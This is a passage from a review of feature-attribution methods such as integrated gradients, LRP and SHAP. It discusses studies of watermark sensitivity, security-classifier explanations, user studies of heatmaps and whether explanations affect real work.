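Clark and colleagues then explained the outputs of all the networks for the same test images, with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and deconvolution, an early method that passes signals backwards through a network. They ignored the signs of the scores and divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image.

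This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, regardless of how the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Watermarks received more importance in networks trained without them than in the other networks.

An edge detector, which uses no trained model, also highlighted the watermark. When the researchers reversed the brightness coding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks were about as accurate as before, but SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average slope by its value,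 so reversing the coding gives a bright watermark a smaller multiplier.

A second experiment made photographs of animals and vehicles brighter or darker. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whether or not brightness had been a clue during training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these scores depend far more on a feature's visual prominence than on what the network learned. They dispute a well-known success from 2019, when Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to discover that an image classifier relied on a photographer's watermark to recognise horses. The watermark was a real clue in that dataset, but LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier had ignored it.

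The study is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the scores misdescribe the network. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test images, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and some of the importance assigned to it may be accurate. Ignoring the scores' signs also hides whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog", as it should after confounded training. The researchers tested only one type of network and used each method's default settings.

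### Six methods on security systems

An older comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), covered practical qualities as well as accuracy. It tested six methods on four neural networks. Two detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. One method, LEMNA, was designed for security and approximates the model with several linear models at once.

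| Method | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

These are averages over the four systems. Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME if the user can't see inside the network.

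The last three methods have perfect overlap because they involve no random sampling, and they would have it even if their scores were wrong. LIME's overlap is low partly because it used only 500 altered inputs to explain apps with as many as half a million features.

Gradients did about as well as LRP on the two detectors with yes-or-no features. This is probably because multiplying a derivative by a feature value of 1 leaves it unchanged, so sensitivity and contribution rank the features that are present in the same order. On the detector that read an app's raw instructions, the area was 0.858 for gradients and 0.504 for LRP.

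Randomly removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also often had no change in the verdict to learn from. For one harmless app, SHAP returned zero for every feature. The researchers estimated that this problem affected more than 65% of the dataset for one of the Android systems.

The networks had only four to six layers, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold for current systems.

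### Do the scores help people judge a model?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 members of the public whether an image classifier's answers were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's answer and its confidence. Some people also saw one of four visual aids:

- a heatmap from Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer of the network;
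- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small area that best preserves the output;
- a heatmap from an object detector that ignored the classifier;
- three similar photographs from the class that the classifier had chosen.

The photographs came from ImageNet, or from a harder subset of it with 120 dog breeds. A third of them contained small changes designed to fool the classifier, and the classifier had mislabeled half of the rest.

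| Aid | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and the differences between the heatmaps were not significant. On dog images, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar photographs than with confidence scores alone.

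Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the others by how often they occur in the original dataset. On ImageNet, accepting the classifier's answers whenever its confidence passed a threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People were right 84.8% of the time when they saw only the confidence, and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. But people shown the object detector's heatmap also did better than the classifier alone, so some of the benefit may come from pointing out the object rather than explaining the classifier. In the dog task, people did worse than the classifier alone.

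Three automatic measures of heatmap quality correlated poorly with people's accuracy. All three check whether the heatmap overlaps a box drawn around the object, so this result doesn't show whether deletion tests predict usefulness. The study also leaves out plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, because a pilot found their heatmaps too noisy to be useful.

An explanation can also do harm by making people less careful. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021), who found that people more readily trust a prediction that comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

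### Do they affect real work?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explanations of all kinds rarely influence real work and that people often generate explanations and then discard them. They blame researchers' habit of developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining models, all from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 11% formally defined what they were trying to explain, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

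In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 71% had used feature attribution. More respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to use (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Although 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, 44% said explanations had helped them significantly, and another 32% said moderately.

Those answers seem to conflict with the claim that explanations rarely matter. But Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The survey is also too small to show how often explanations change a decision.

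Researchers have sometimes used attribution to find a real weakness in a system. When Warnecke and colleagues examined the PDF detector, counts of JavaScript elements received the highest scores for malicious files. They then checked the dataset and found JavaScript in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. An attacker might therefore evade the detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript. The detector also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with security.

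The scores for the source-code system often highlighted semicolons and brackets, which suggested that it had memorised quirks of its training data. Warnecke and colleagues say they found irrelevant features in all four systems, but they describe these features for only three. In the fourth, which read raw instructions from Android apps, the highest scores led them to the code that one family of malware used to intercept text messages and phone calls.

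The evidence about JavaScript is the most convincing, because the researchers confirmed it with a count that didn't depend on any attribution method. They could have gone further by removing the JavaScript from malicious files while keeping the files harmful, then checking whether the detector still caught them.
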